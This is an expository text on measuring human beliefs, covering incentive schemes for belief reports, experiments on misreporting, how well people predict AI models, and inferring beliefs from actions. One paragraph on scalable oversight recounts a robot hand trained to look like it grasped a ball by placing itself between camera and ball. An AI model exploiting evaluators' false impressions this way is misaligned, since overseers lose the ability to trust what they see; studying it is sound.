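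| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report is the best, but only by a small margin. In one of Hossain and Okui's experiments, described by Charness and colleagues, participants reported the chance of drawing a ball of a certain colour from an urn whose contents they knew. Risk-averse people gave more accurate reports under the binarized rule than when the Brier score set their payment directly. But when the true chance was 10% or 90%, people's reports were inaccurate under both rules.

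### What happened when people saw the payments

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule more closely. It is normally hard to tell whether people have reported their beliefs honestly, because nobody else knows what they believe. The researchers therefore told participants the probability before asking for it. For example, they said that the red urn had an 8-in-10 chance of being selected, then asked how likely it was that the selected urn was red. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the \$8 prize should have said 80%.

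Each participant did this in ten rounds, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The researchers counted any other answer as a false report. Everyone was told that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 students differed in what else they learned:

| Information about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true figure was not 50% |
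|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of the rule as well, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The description, the exact chances of winning and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The description and exact chances, without the calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Seeing the exact incentives made people less honest. Of those who saw the chances without a calculator, 15% gave the true figure in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who were told only that accuracy paid best. Few of the errors were small slips. False reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average, and they moved towards 50% more often than towards the nearer extreme.

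The table of payments suggests why. Someone who lowers their report from 80% to 70% reduces their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. Red is four times as likely as blue, so the change lowers their overall chance of winning, but it looks attractive to someone who doesn't do the sum. When a calculator did the sum for people, the pull towards 50% disappeared. Confusion about the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because false reports were still more common among people with the calculator than among people who had seen no numbers.

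Two further tests suggest that the payments caused the false reports. One group was given no numbers at the start but saw its chances of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the other test, participants chose between pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances as the binarized rule and were not asked about their beliefs. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

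This bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men had been more confident than women of winning an arithmetic tournament. When participants did not see the payoffs, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than equally able men did. The gap was 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, among participants who saw the payoffs.

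An assistant's measured effect could shrink in the same way. Danz and colleagues estimate that the pull to the centre moved the average report about 29% of the way to 50% when the true figure was 20% or 80%. Suppose an assistant raises a visitor's belief that they are at the north entrance from 50% to 80%. With a pull of that size, the average report would be about 71%, and the measured improvement would be nearly a third too small.

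In a later review, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson find that the most popular methods of paying for beliefs fail tests of this kind. But these experiments don't show that payment itself causes false reports. The group with the fewest false reports could also win \$8, and only one of its 60 members asked afterwards how the payment worked.

### Unpaid answers

Researchers disagree about whether paying people to report their beliefs is worthwhile. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. Charness and colleagues reviewed much of the same research and found only two studies with credible statistics in which a complex payment method clearly beat plain questions.

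The disagreement is partly about what makes a report better. In one of those two studies, people predicted another player's moves, and those who were paid gave reports further from 50%. The researcher took this as a sign that payment had made people answer less randomly. Charness and colleagues reply that the unpaid participants may have been honestly unsure. The other study is stronger evidence for payment. Participants judged which of two circles contained more dots and rated their confidence, and a noticeable number of the unpaid ones left the rating at its default of 75%.

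That second study used a payment method called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, or BDM. The participant reports the probability of an event, and a computer then draws a number between 0% and 100%. If the draw is lower than the report, the participant wins a prize if the event happens. If the draw is higher, they win the prize with a probability equal to the draw. Someone who overstates their belief may therefore end up betting on the event when the draw would have given them a better chance of winning.

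*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared BDM, the binarized rule and unpaid questions. It too used probabilities that the researchers had given to the participants. Both payment methods took more time and effort than unpaid questions, and both made people's reports less accurate, the binarized rule more so than BDM. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the study, people who were good with numbers made fewer errors under BDM but did no better than others under the binarized rule.

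Payment may have had little to improve, because people can repeat a probability they have just read with little effort. In an experiment that Charness and colleagues describe, people had to work out a probability from a series of draws. BDM helped participants with strong reasoning skills, but unpaid questions did better when the draws carried no information and people only had to repeat what they already knew. Working out where one is in an unfamiliar building seems closer to working out a probability from informative draws.

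Simpler rewards may avoid some of these problems. A researcher could pay a prize for naming the correct entrance, but a series of choices would also show how sure the person is. For example, the researcher offers either a prize if the visitor is at the north entrance or a 60% chance of the same prize wherever the visitor is. Rosa should bet on the entrance, and Tom should take the 60% chance. If the researcher repeats the offer with other percentages and pays for one choice at random, the percentage at which a person switches is roughly how likely they think it is that the visitor is at the north entrance. This is a form of BDM, but Charness and colleagues think it is easier to understand than the usual form. They also note that few studies have compared simple rewards with unpaid questions.

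### When the question changes the choice

Asking people what they believe can make them think harder about the task. In experiments where people decide how much to contribute to a common pool, one study found that asking for their beliefs lowered contributions, another found that it raised them, and a third found no difference. Charness and colleagues consider the matter unsettled. Asking only after the task keeps the question from influencing people's choices, but they may then adjust their beliefs to fit what they did.

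Paying people for both the task and an accurate belief report creates another problem, because they can use the report to hedge. A visitor who turns left on the assumption that they are at the north entrance loses the task reward if they are at the south one. They can offset some of that loss by overstating the chance that they are at the south entrance. Researchers can reduce this hedging by paying for only the task or the report, chosen at random.

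Random payment isn't enough when the question is about the person's own choice. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, give the example of a multiple-choice question followed by "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" Suppose a student thinks that answers A and B are equally likely and that C is certainly wrong. The student can win \$2 for a correct answer and, under the binarized rule, \$8 for the belief report. Choosing A and reporting 50% earns \$7 on average, \$1 from the answer and \$6 from the report. Choosing C and reporting 0% earns \$8 for certain, so the student earns more by giving an answer they know is wrong.

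Here a larger reward for the correct answer solves the problem. At \$8, choosing A is worth \$10 on average and choosing C is still worth \$8. But for some questions, no payment scheme can work. Pęski and Stewart write $u(a,\theta)$ for the task reward when the person chooses action $a$ and the state is $\theta$, and $X(a,\theta)$ for the quantity the researcher asks about. They prove that a researcher can reward an honest estimate of $X$ without distorting the choice whenever

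$$X(a,\theta) = \gamma(a)\,\big[u(a,\theta) + d(\theta)\big] + \kappa(a)$$

or when $X$ has the same form with $u$ left out. The term $d(\theta)$ can be anything that doesn't depend on the choice, while $\gamma(a)$, which can't be zero, and $\kappa(a)$ only rescale and shift the question for each action.

The condition covers the reward a person expects and their expected regret, which is how much less they expect to earn than if they had known the state. It also covers any question whose answer doesn't depend on the choice, such as which entrance the visitor came in by. For a single multiple-choice question, it covers nothing else. The proof looks at beliefs for which two actions are equally good and better than all others. A person with such a belief will choose the action with the higher expected payment from the belief question, however small the difference, so that expected payment must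 be the same for both actions.

On a test with several questions, a researcher can also ask how much a student expects to improve from the first half to the second, but not how likely the student is to score above some cutoff. Any payment that rewarded honest answers to the cutoff question would let some students earn more by changing their answers on the test, for instance by failing on purpose and confidently predicting it.

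Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, show that researchers can get around this limit by asking more questions. Their example is a person who chooses between a fixed payment for each problem solved and a tournament, and then estimates the chance of earning at least a certain amount. Against three brilliant opponents, the fixed payment is the better choice. But the tournament makes the estimate easy, because the person is sure to lose. To remove this temptation, the researcher asks for the estimate under both options, whichever one the person chose. With $Y$ for the quantity of interest and $r_j$ for the estimate under action $a_j$, the person who chose $a_i$ receives a prize with a chance that rises with

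$$u(a_i,\theta) - \sum_j \big[Y(a_j,\theta) - r_j\big]^2$$

The sum is the same whichever action the person took, so only the task reward can influence the choice. Chen, Wang and Zhang prove that this works for any quantity and any task. The researcher may need to ask as many as one question per action, which is tedious when there are fifty options. The researcher must also work out what would have happened under the actions the person didn't take. This is possible in a simulator but usually not on a real journey.

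If the researcher wants to ask only a fixed set of questions, the set as a whole has to satisfy a condition similar to Pęski and Stewart's, at least if the payment is to keep working when people slightly misread a question.

These proofs are about people who choose whatever pays best, and the participants in Danz and colleagues' experiment often didn't. The proofs are still useful, because the most honest group in that experiment had only the researchers' word that accuracy paid best, and researchers can in good conscience say that only if it is true.

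This is mostly good news for judging an assistant, because the researcher wants to know about the state, not the user's choice. But in many tasks the choice affects the state. A visitor's position, for example, depends on where they walk. If the researcher pays for accurate reports of position, the visitor may stay beside a sculpture they recognise instead of looking for the lift.

### Asking the users of an AI assistant

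A study could test whether the phone gives visitors a better idea of the building by asking them for probabilities, such as how likely it is that the lift is to the left. The researchers would draw the questions at random from a long list that includes places the phone never mentioned, so that visitors couldn't tell which facts to memorise. They could also include a few questions whose answers they had supplied, like the 8-in-10 urn. Visitors who answered 65% to the urn question would probably also be shading their other answers towards the middle.

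The evidence favours paying a flat fee, or offering a prize with a short, truthful assurance that accurate answers give the best chance of winning. The researchers could provide the full rules on request. If they pay for both the walk and the answers, they should pay each visitor for only one of the two, chosen at random, and the paid answers should be about the building rather than about how well the visitor is doing.

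The researchers would first question visitors before the phone gives any help, to establish what visitors can already work out for themselves. They would ask more questions at unpredictable stops along the way, with the phone silent and out of reach. This would be easier in a virtual building, where the researchers could also blank the view. They would ask the last questions at the end of the route, before visitors learn whether they found the right room, because knowing the result would affect their answers.

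The participants should be newcomers to the building, since people who already know it have little to learn from the phone. The researchers would randomly assign them to four groups: phone and questions, phone only, questions only, and neither. Comparing the two groups that answer questions would show how the phone affected people's beliefs. Comparing the two groups that have the phone would show whether the questions changed how people found their way. If the participants who answered questions are better at finding another route when a corridor is closed, the questions have probably taught them something about the building, and their belief scores will be too high to represent people who use the phone without being questioned.

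## Measuring beliefs about the AI system itself

The questions in that study would be about the building, but researchers could also ask about the phone, such as how often it names the right place or what it would have said if the visitor had come in on the other side. The answers also express beliefs, and researchers can score them by the same rules. Here the state is the assistant's behaviour, so researchers can easily find the truth by running the assistant and seeing what it does.

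Most of this work comes from *interpretability*, the field that tries to make AI models understandable to people. Its researchers call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict what it will do with new inputs. They can judge an explanation of a model by how much it improves people's predictions.

### Predicting a model's output

There are two main tests. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, and predicts the output after a change to the input. For example, if a model rates a film review as positive, the person might predict whether it would still do so without the word "gripping".

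*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the counterfactual test in two phases. A model $M$ gives the answer $y$ to an input $x$, and $x'$ is the changed input. The person first predicts the new answer from $x$, $y$ and $x'$ alone, then predicts it with the help of an explanation $e$ of the original answer. With $\hat{y}$ for the person's prediction, the gain from the explanation is

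$$\text{gain} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x, y, e, x') = M(x')\big] - \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x, y, x') = M(x')\big]$$

If people are right 60% of the time without explanations and 70% of the time with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. The gain in forward simulation is calculated the same way.

An explanation can help people predict a model's output without teaching them how the model works. LIME, a widely used tool, lists the input features that counted most for or against the model's output, but it also displays an estimate of that output, so people can "predict" the output by reading the estimate. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Explanations in ordinary language can also reveal the output, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids them in its tests, using only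 lists of important input features.

People can also predict an accurate model's answers by working out the correct answers themselves. If a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, someone who knows the subject will predict 90% of its answers without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal chose test items on which the model was right and wrong equally often, so that this strategy would do no better than chance. They also measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations. They made people predict every item because, if people could skip items, an explanation that applies to only a few cases would look better than it is.

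The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to classify whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

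Across the five kinds of explanation, only two of 20 comparisons showed a significant improvement, and chance alone would produce one significant result on average. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. A method that showed people the stored example most similar to each case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10 points, from about 63%. People also saw the examples a second time, which may have helped them with or without an explanation.

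Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them in the counterfactual test. They gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several methods that did not clearly improve their predictions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies of explanations. They concluded that explanations make people feel that they understand a model better but have mixed effects on their scores on tests of understanding.

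### When a language model explains itself

A language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how the model reached that answer, but it could still help people predict the model's later answers. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. They suggest that judging explanations by how well they help users predict a model's output suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. This seems plausible, because an explanation of what belongs in a summary applies to the next article, while a fact about one illness may not apply to another.

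In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. Hong and Roth told them to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it would be wrong. The volunteers made predictions with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

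| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantity word, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Relevant facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
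| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth describe the overall result as a modest improvement. With about 100 questions of each kind, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The kind of question mattered far more than the explanation, and when the new question reversed an assumption, people were right less than half the time.

Confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The researchers didn't attach probabilities to their scale, but if 1 means 50% sure and 5 means certain, average confidence rose from 78% to 92% while accuracy barely moved. If everyone had been that confident on every question, the average Brier score would have worsened from 0.26 to 0.32, and someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. The real scores may have been better, since people may have been more confident when they were right. But reporting only the gain in accuracy would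 miss the possibility that the explanations made people's beliefs worse.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a rule they can apply to the new question. They struggled when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

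Studies with people are hard to run on a large scale, so researchers increasingly use language models as the predictors, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes. But the models that Hong and Roth used this way gained between 15 and 32 points on average, while people gained two.

### How often the AI will be right

Someone deciding whether to accept an AI's answer needs to estimate only how likely it is to be right, not what it will be. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied this belief in 240 people who used an AI for three tasks. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time for checking grammar, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the task order varied.

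Before the first round, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in that round. In each round, they chose to answer themselves or to let the AI answer, and then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one. They then gave the same rating for the next round.

How far a belief should move after one answer depends on how firmly the person held it. To find this out, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. Suppose a participant starts at 60%, and expects to move to 64% after a correct answer and to 54% after an incorrect one. This person is reasoning as if they had already seen nine answers, 5.4 of them correct. With $b_0$ for the starting belief, $n_0$ for the number of imagined answers and $c_t$ for the number of correct answers in the first $t$ rounds,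 Bayes' rule gives

$$b_t = \frac{n_0 b_0 + c_t}{n_0 + t}$$

People's reports moved in the right direction but only about half as far as this formula requires. The main estimate was 0.52 of the correct distance, and other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave 0.47 to 0.49. Our participant would have gone from 60% to about 62% after a correct answer, instead of 64%. The benchmark is built from people's own predictions of how they would react, so they moved roughly half as far as they had said they would.

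People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy best predicted whether they let it answer. A belief 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating at the same level of self-confidence, while being 10 points more confident in one's own ability was associated with about 14% lower odds at the same level of belief in the AI. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive delegation. But they didn't assign beliefs at random, and people who generally trust machines both rated the AI higher at the start and delegated more. The link between belief and delegation remained after the researchers adjusted for this general trust, which makes their conclusion more plausible but doesn't prove it.

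The researchers also report that people carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief about 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated, but someone who doesn't know how an AI's abilities are related could reasonably treat its skill at grammar as some evidence of its skill at planning travel. The size of the effect is also unclear. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, it fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant, so the original pattern may mostly show that some people rate AI highly at everything. This comparison is also weak evidence, because each person moved to a new task only twice.

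### Reports that don't move

In August 2026 the same researchers published a reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), that changes how to read the result about updating. They found that 67.3% of the reports were the same as the one before. The reports that did change moved by an average of 0.95 of the Bayesian distance. So participants usually kept their answer and, when they changed it, moved about the right amount, rather than moving half as far as they should each time.

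This doesn't show that people follow Bayes' rule when they pay attention, because selecting only the reports that changed favors larger changes. The researchers warn against treating 0.95 as a rate of learning. A person's belief can also change without changing their report. Suppose our participant updates perfectly but rounds to the nearest 10. After two correct answers in a row, their belief goes from 60% to 64% to 67%, and they report 60, 60 and 70. The reports hide the first update and make the second look about three times as large as it was.

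However, rounding can hide only small changes in belief. If the AI then made enough mistakes to finish with three correct answers out of ten, the same participant should end at 44% and would have to change their report. Some participants gave the same report in all 30 rounds. At the end of a task, their reports were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else, although the two groups had started about equally far off. Either these participants had failed to learn how good the AI was, or they had stopped using the scale to express what they had learned. The second possibility matters for any study that asks the same question many times, because researchers can't tell from unchanged answers alone whether a participant is tired of answering or unwilling to change their mind.

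### Expecting an AI to struggle where people do

A person's belief about an AI can be accurate on average but wrong about individual questions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests to people and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems, whether people found them easy or hard.

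The researchers then asked 911 other people to solve some of the problems themselves and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. They paid participants for accuracy using the binarized rule, described in simple terms. The average forecast was 80%, very close to the truth. But forecasts averaged about 90% on the problems people found easiest and about 65% on the hardest, when they should have been roughly the same on both. Participants were also overconfident, giving ChatGPT a 100% chance in 43% of the forecasts. Any such forecast would have an infinitely bad log score if ChatGPT had failed the problem. A single question about ChatGPT's overall accuracy would not have revealed these errors.

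Dreyfuss and Raux call this pattern *human projection*. It also affected what people learned from examples. People raised their expectations of ChatGPT more when it solved a problem that humans find hard than when it solved an easy one, and lowered them more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. These inferences would be sensible about a school pupil, but they were poor ones about ChatGPT because its errors were unrelated to how hard humans found the problems.

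A further experiment tested whether experience would correct the mistake. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. The human was right on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of people settled on this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers described it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only about 59 people, but their direction fits the idea that a humanlike presentation encourages people to expect humanlike strengths.

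Projection can also make people give up on an AI. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Other parents had rated all of these answers as useless, but one group saw more sensible misunderstandings than the other. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more sensible mistake than advice on baby food. The stranger mistakes lowered people's belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the sensible ones did, and 39% of the parents who saw them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this was an overreaction because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. The parents couldn't know that, and a strange mistake might be a good reason to stop using some other system.

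### Knowing the AI and knowing the world

Suppose a fault makes the phone announce "north entrance" to everyone, wherever they come in. A visitor who has noticed the fault can predict the announcement and would get a perfect score on a forward simulation test. But they learn nothing from the announcement about where they are, so they still think there is a 50% chance that they are at the north entrance. Another visitor, who has read the sign above the door, knows which entrance they are at but may be unable to predict the announcement.

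The lander display was an example of the second kind. Its players could have a true belief about the craft's tilt because they mistook the exaggerated line for the real angle. The first kind can arise with explanations from language models. If a model gives a false answer with a convincing explanation, the reader may accept the answer and also correctly predict that the model will repeat it. Hong and Roth's test would score that prediction as a success, since it compares people's predictions with GPT-4's answers, whether or not those answers were right.

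The two kinds of belief affect each other, because people need to know how reliable an assistant is to learn from it. Suppose a visitor begins at 50% and believes that the phone names the right entrance with probability $r$, whichever entrance it is. After hearing "north", they should assign probability $r$ to north being the right entrance. If the phone is right 60% of the time, a visitor who knows this gets an average Brier score of 0.24 for the entrance. One who ignores the phone stays at 50% and gets 0.25. A visitor who thinks the phone is right 90% of the time gets 0.33, which is worse than ignoring it.

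Sometimes the fact that matters is what the AI itself has done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Some evaluators rewarded it when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, so their false belief became part of the robot's training. Lang and Forré propose estimating what evaluators believed they saw, so that the reward goes to the grasp they had in mind rather than to the appearance of one. Their work is theoretical. Because they doubt that people hold probabilities over everything a robot might have done, they describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", each with a number for how strongly the person thinks it is present.

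Beliefs about an AI also go out of date when the AI changes, while beliefs about a building, such as where the lift is, mostly don't. Someone who had learned exactly which problems ChatGPT failed in August 2023 would have to learn again after the next version came out. Researchers who score both kinds of belief should therefore report them separately and record which version of the assistant people used.

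## Inferring beliefs from actions

Asking people what they believe takes time and can change how they do the task. An assistant can instead record what people do, and ASE used such records to learn how its users interpreted what they saw. If researchers could reliably infer beliefs from actions, they could score the beliefs of people using an assistant in everyday life, where it is hardest to interrupt them with questions. This is difficult because an action also depends on what the person wants and how they choose.

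### Working backwards

ASE's way of learning from actions is one case of a general method. Researchers assume a goal and a policy, then look for the belief that makes the recorded actions most likely. They can also use Bayes' rule to weigh all the candidates. If a belief $b$ stays the same while the person takes actions $a_1$ to $a_T$, its probability given those actions is

$$p(b \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \propto p(b) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid b)$$

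Here $p(b)$ is how plausible the researchers thought it was that the person held this belief before they saw any actions. For the policy $\pi$, most researchers use a *softmax* rule, under which people prefer better actions but sometimes take worse ones:

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{Q(b,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(b,a')/\tau}}$$

$Q(b,a)$ is the reward that a person with belief $b$ expects from action $a$. The *temperature* $\tau$ sets how random their choices are. When $\tau$ is near zero, they almost always take the action that seems best, and when it is high, they choose almost at random.

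Suppose our visitor wants the lift, which is to the left from the north entrance and to the right from the south one. The correct turn is worth 1 and the wrong turn is worth nothing. A visitor who gives the north entrance probability $b$ expects $b$ from turning left and $1-b$ from turning right, so

$$\pi(\text{left} \mid b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2b-1)/\tau}}$$

A visitor who turns left on 95% of such occasions must have a belief of about 80% if $\tau$ is 0.2, but only about 65% if $\tau$ is 0.1. The turns determine only the ratio $(2b-1)/\tau$, so a visitor who is 65% sure and seldom slips can't be distinguished from one who is 80% sure and slips more often. If both were at the north entrance, their log scores would be −0.43 and −0.22. Caring twice as much about finding the lift has the same effect as halving the temperature. Researchers therefore have to fix some of these quantities before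 they can infer the others.

### What researchers assume, and how they check

ASE infers how people update their beliefs about the state. Earlier, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred people's beliefs about how the world responds to their actions, such as how hard a thruster pushes. As in ASE, they assume known goals and a near-optimal policy, and they also assume that the beliefs don't change. If a player keeps hitting the ground, the researchers look for a version of the game's physics in which the same button presses would have made sense.

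The researchers first tested the method on simulated users whose beliefs they had set themselves. One user steered a point towards a target as if inertia did not exist, and so kept overshooting. The method inferred this mistaken belief. Twelve people then played a lunar lander game with nine possible landing sites. The researchers compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. They used this finding to build an assistant that replaced each button press with the action most likely to produce the movement the player seemed to expect. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

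Reddy and colleagues did not ask the players how fast they thought the game was. They take the better landings as evidence for the inferred beliefs. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped even a player with accurate beliefs. The researchers also point out that people who know the real physics may plan with a simpler version because the real physics is too hard to work with. Such players would act on the inferred physics without believing it.

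In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) infer beliefs and costs together. They study a simulated animal that travels between two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and the box's colour gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. Travelling and opening a box each have a cost. The researchers assume that the animal follows a softmax policy and knows how the task works, but may be wrong about the task's parameters, such as how often food appears. From what the animal saw and did, they infer the parameter values it believes, the cost it attaches to each action, and how likely it thought each box was to contain food at each moment.

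After 5,000 steps, the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the animal's real ones, which the researchers knew because they had programmed them. However, the method overestimated how often the animal expected food to appear and underestimated how often it expected food to disappear. An animal with the inferred beliefs would open the boxes more often, but the method also overestimated the penalty for opening them, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. When the researchers ran a new simulation with the inferred numbers, the animal behaved much like the original, so matching behaviour was a poor check on the beliefs. Wu and colleagues say that more data would reduce the errors, which seems likely in this task because a change of colour affects what the animal believes about the food but not the penalty for opening the box.

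People's preferences can be unknown too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted to avoid walking past a tempting doughnut shop, or they may have wanted noodles and thought the noodle shop was open. The researchers' program assumes a softmax policy and assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and weakness for immediate temptation. The route suggests that the person likes noodles if they were sure the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed.

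To check the program, Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same route. The program and the people agreed on the three most likely explanations. But the walker was a figure on a drawn map, so it had no real beliefs to compare with these explanations. The agreement shows that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but people sometimes misread each other. The researchers say that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

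### Two players who act alike

In the foraging task, different beliefs and costs led to nearly the same behaviour. They can also lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then no amount of data can tell them apart. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*.

Suppose two people are playing the version of lunar lander from the ASE experiment, in which a line on the screen shows the craft's tilt. Player A sees half the tilt the line shows, and fires a thruster when the tilt seems to reach 10 degrees. Player B sees the line correctly but waits until 20 degrees, perhaps thinking smaller tilts are harmless. If $d$ is the displayed tilt, A fires when $d/2 \geq 10$ and B fires when $d \geq 20$. These conditions are equivalent, so both players fire whenever the line shows 20 degrees or more.

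Now an assistant doubles the displayed tilt. Both players fire when the true tilt is 10 degrees, because the line then shows 20. Their flying improves by the same amount. Here is what they believe when the true tilt is 10 degrees:

| Display | Line shows | Player A believes | Player B believes | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tilt | 10° | 5° | 10° | Neither |
| Doubled tilt | 20° | 10° | 20° | Both |

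The doubled line corrects A's belief but makes B's false. An evaluator who inferred from the better flying that beliefs had improved would be right about A and wrong about B.

Watching more flights wouldn't help. Let $R$ be any record of when a player fired and what the line showed. Since A and B fire under the same condition, $R$ is equally probable for both, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(\text{A} \mid R)}{p(\text{B} \mid R)} = \frac{p(R \mid \text{A})}{p(R \mid \text{B})} \times \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{B})} = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{B})}$$

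Even after a thousand flights, the evaluator has the same odds as at the start. Tripling the displayed tilt instead of doubling it would make both players fire at about 6.7 degrees, so other displays wouldn't help either.

The problem does not depend on the numbers in this example. Suppose a player perceives $h(d)$ when the line shows $d$, and takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h(d))$. Now imagine someone who perceives $d$ correctly and follows the policy

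$$\pi'(a \mid d) = \pi(a \mid h(d))$$

For every player who misreads the line, there could be another who reads it correctly but follows a different rule, and who acts the same way whatever the line shows. Evaluators can rule out the second explanation only if they know something about the player's rule. In the ASE experiment, the researchers assumed that players choose a thruster from the direction of the tilt alone, so late corrections had to come from misreading that direction.

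Reddy and colleagues faced a similar problem in the 2018 study, where several sets of beliefs often explained a person's actions equally well. For example, if someone only ever tries to reach one target, their actions are consistent with believing that every button leads straight to it. The researchers suggest recording people as they pursue several goals. They also suggest favouring beliefs that resemble the real physics, which made the inferred beliefs more accurate for some simulated users but not others.

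Favouring accurate beliefs is risky when the purpose is to find out whether beliefs are accurate. An evaluator who did this with the two players would choose B, who sees the line correctly, and conclude that the doubled line had made the player's beliefs worse. With the same recorded actions, an evaluator who used the ASE assumption about the rule would choose A and conclude that the beliefs had improved.

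### Data that would tell them apart

The simplest solution is to ask the players how far the craft is tilting. When the line shows 20 degrees, Player A should say 10 and Player B should say 20.

Evaluators could also learn each player's rule separately by replacing the line with a spoken number. If both players understand and believe the number, A will fire at "ten" and B at "twenty". As long as each player follows the same rule when shown the line, evaluators can then use the moment they fire to work out what they saw.

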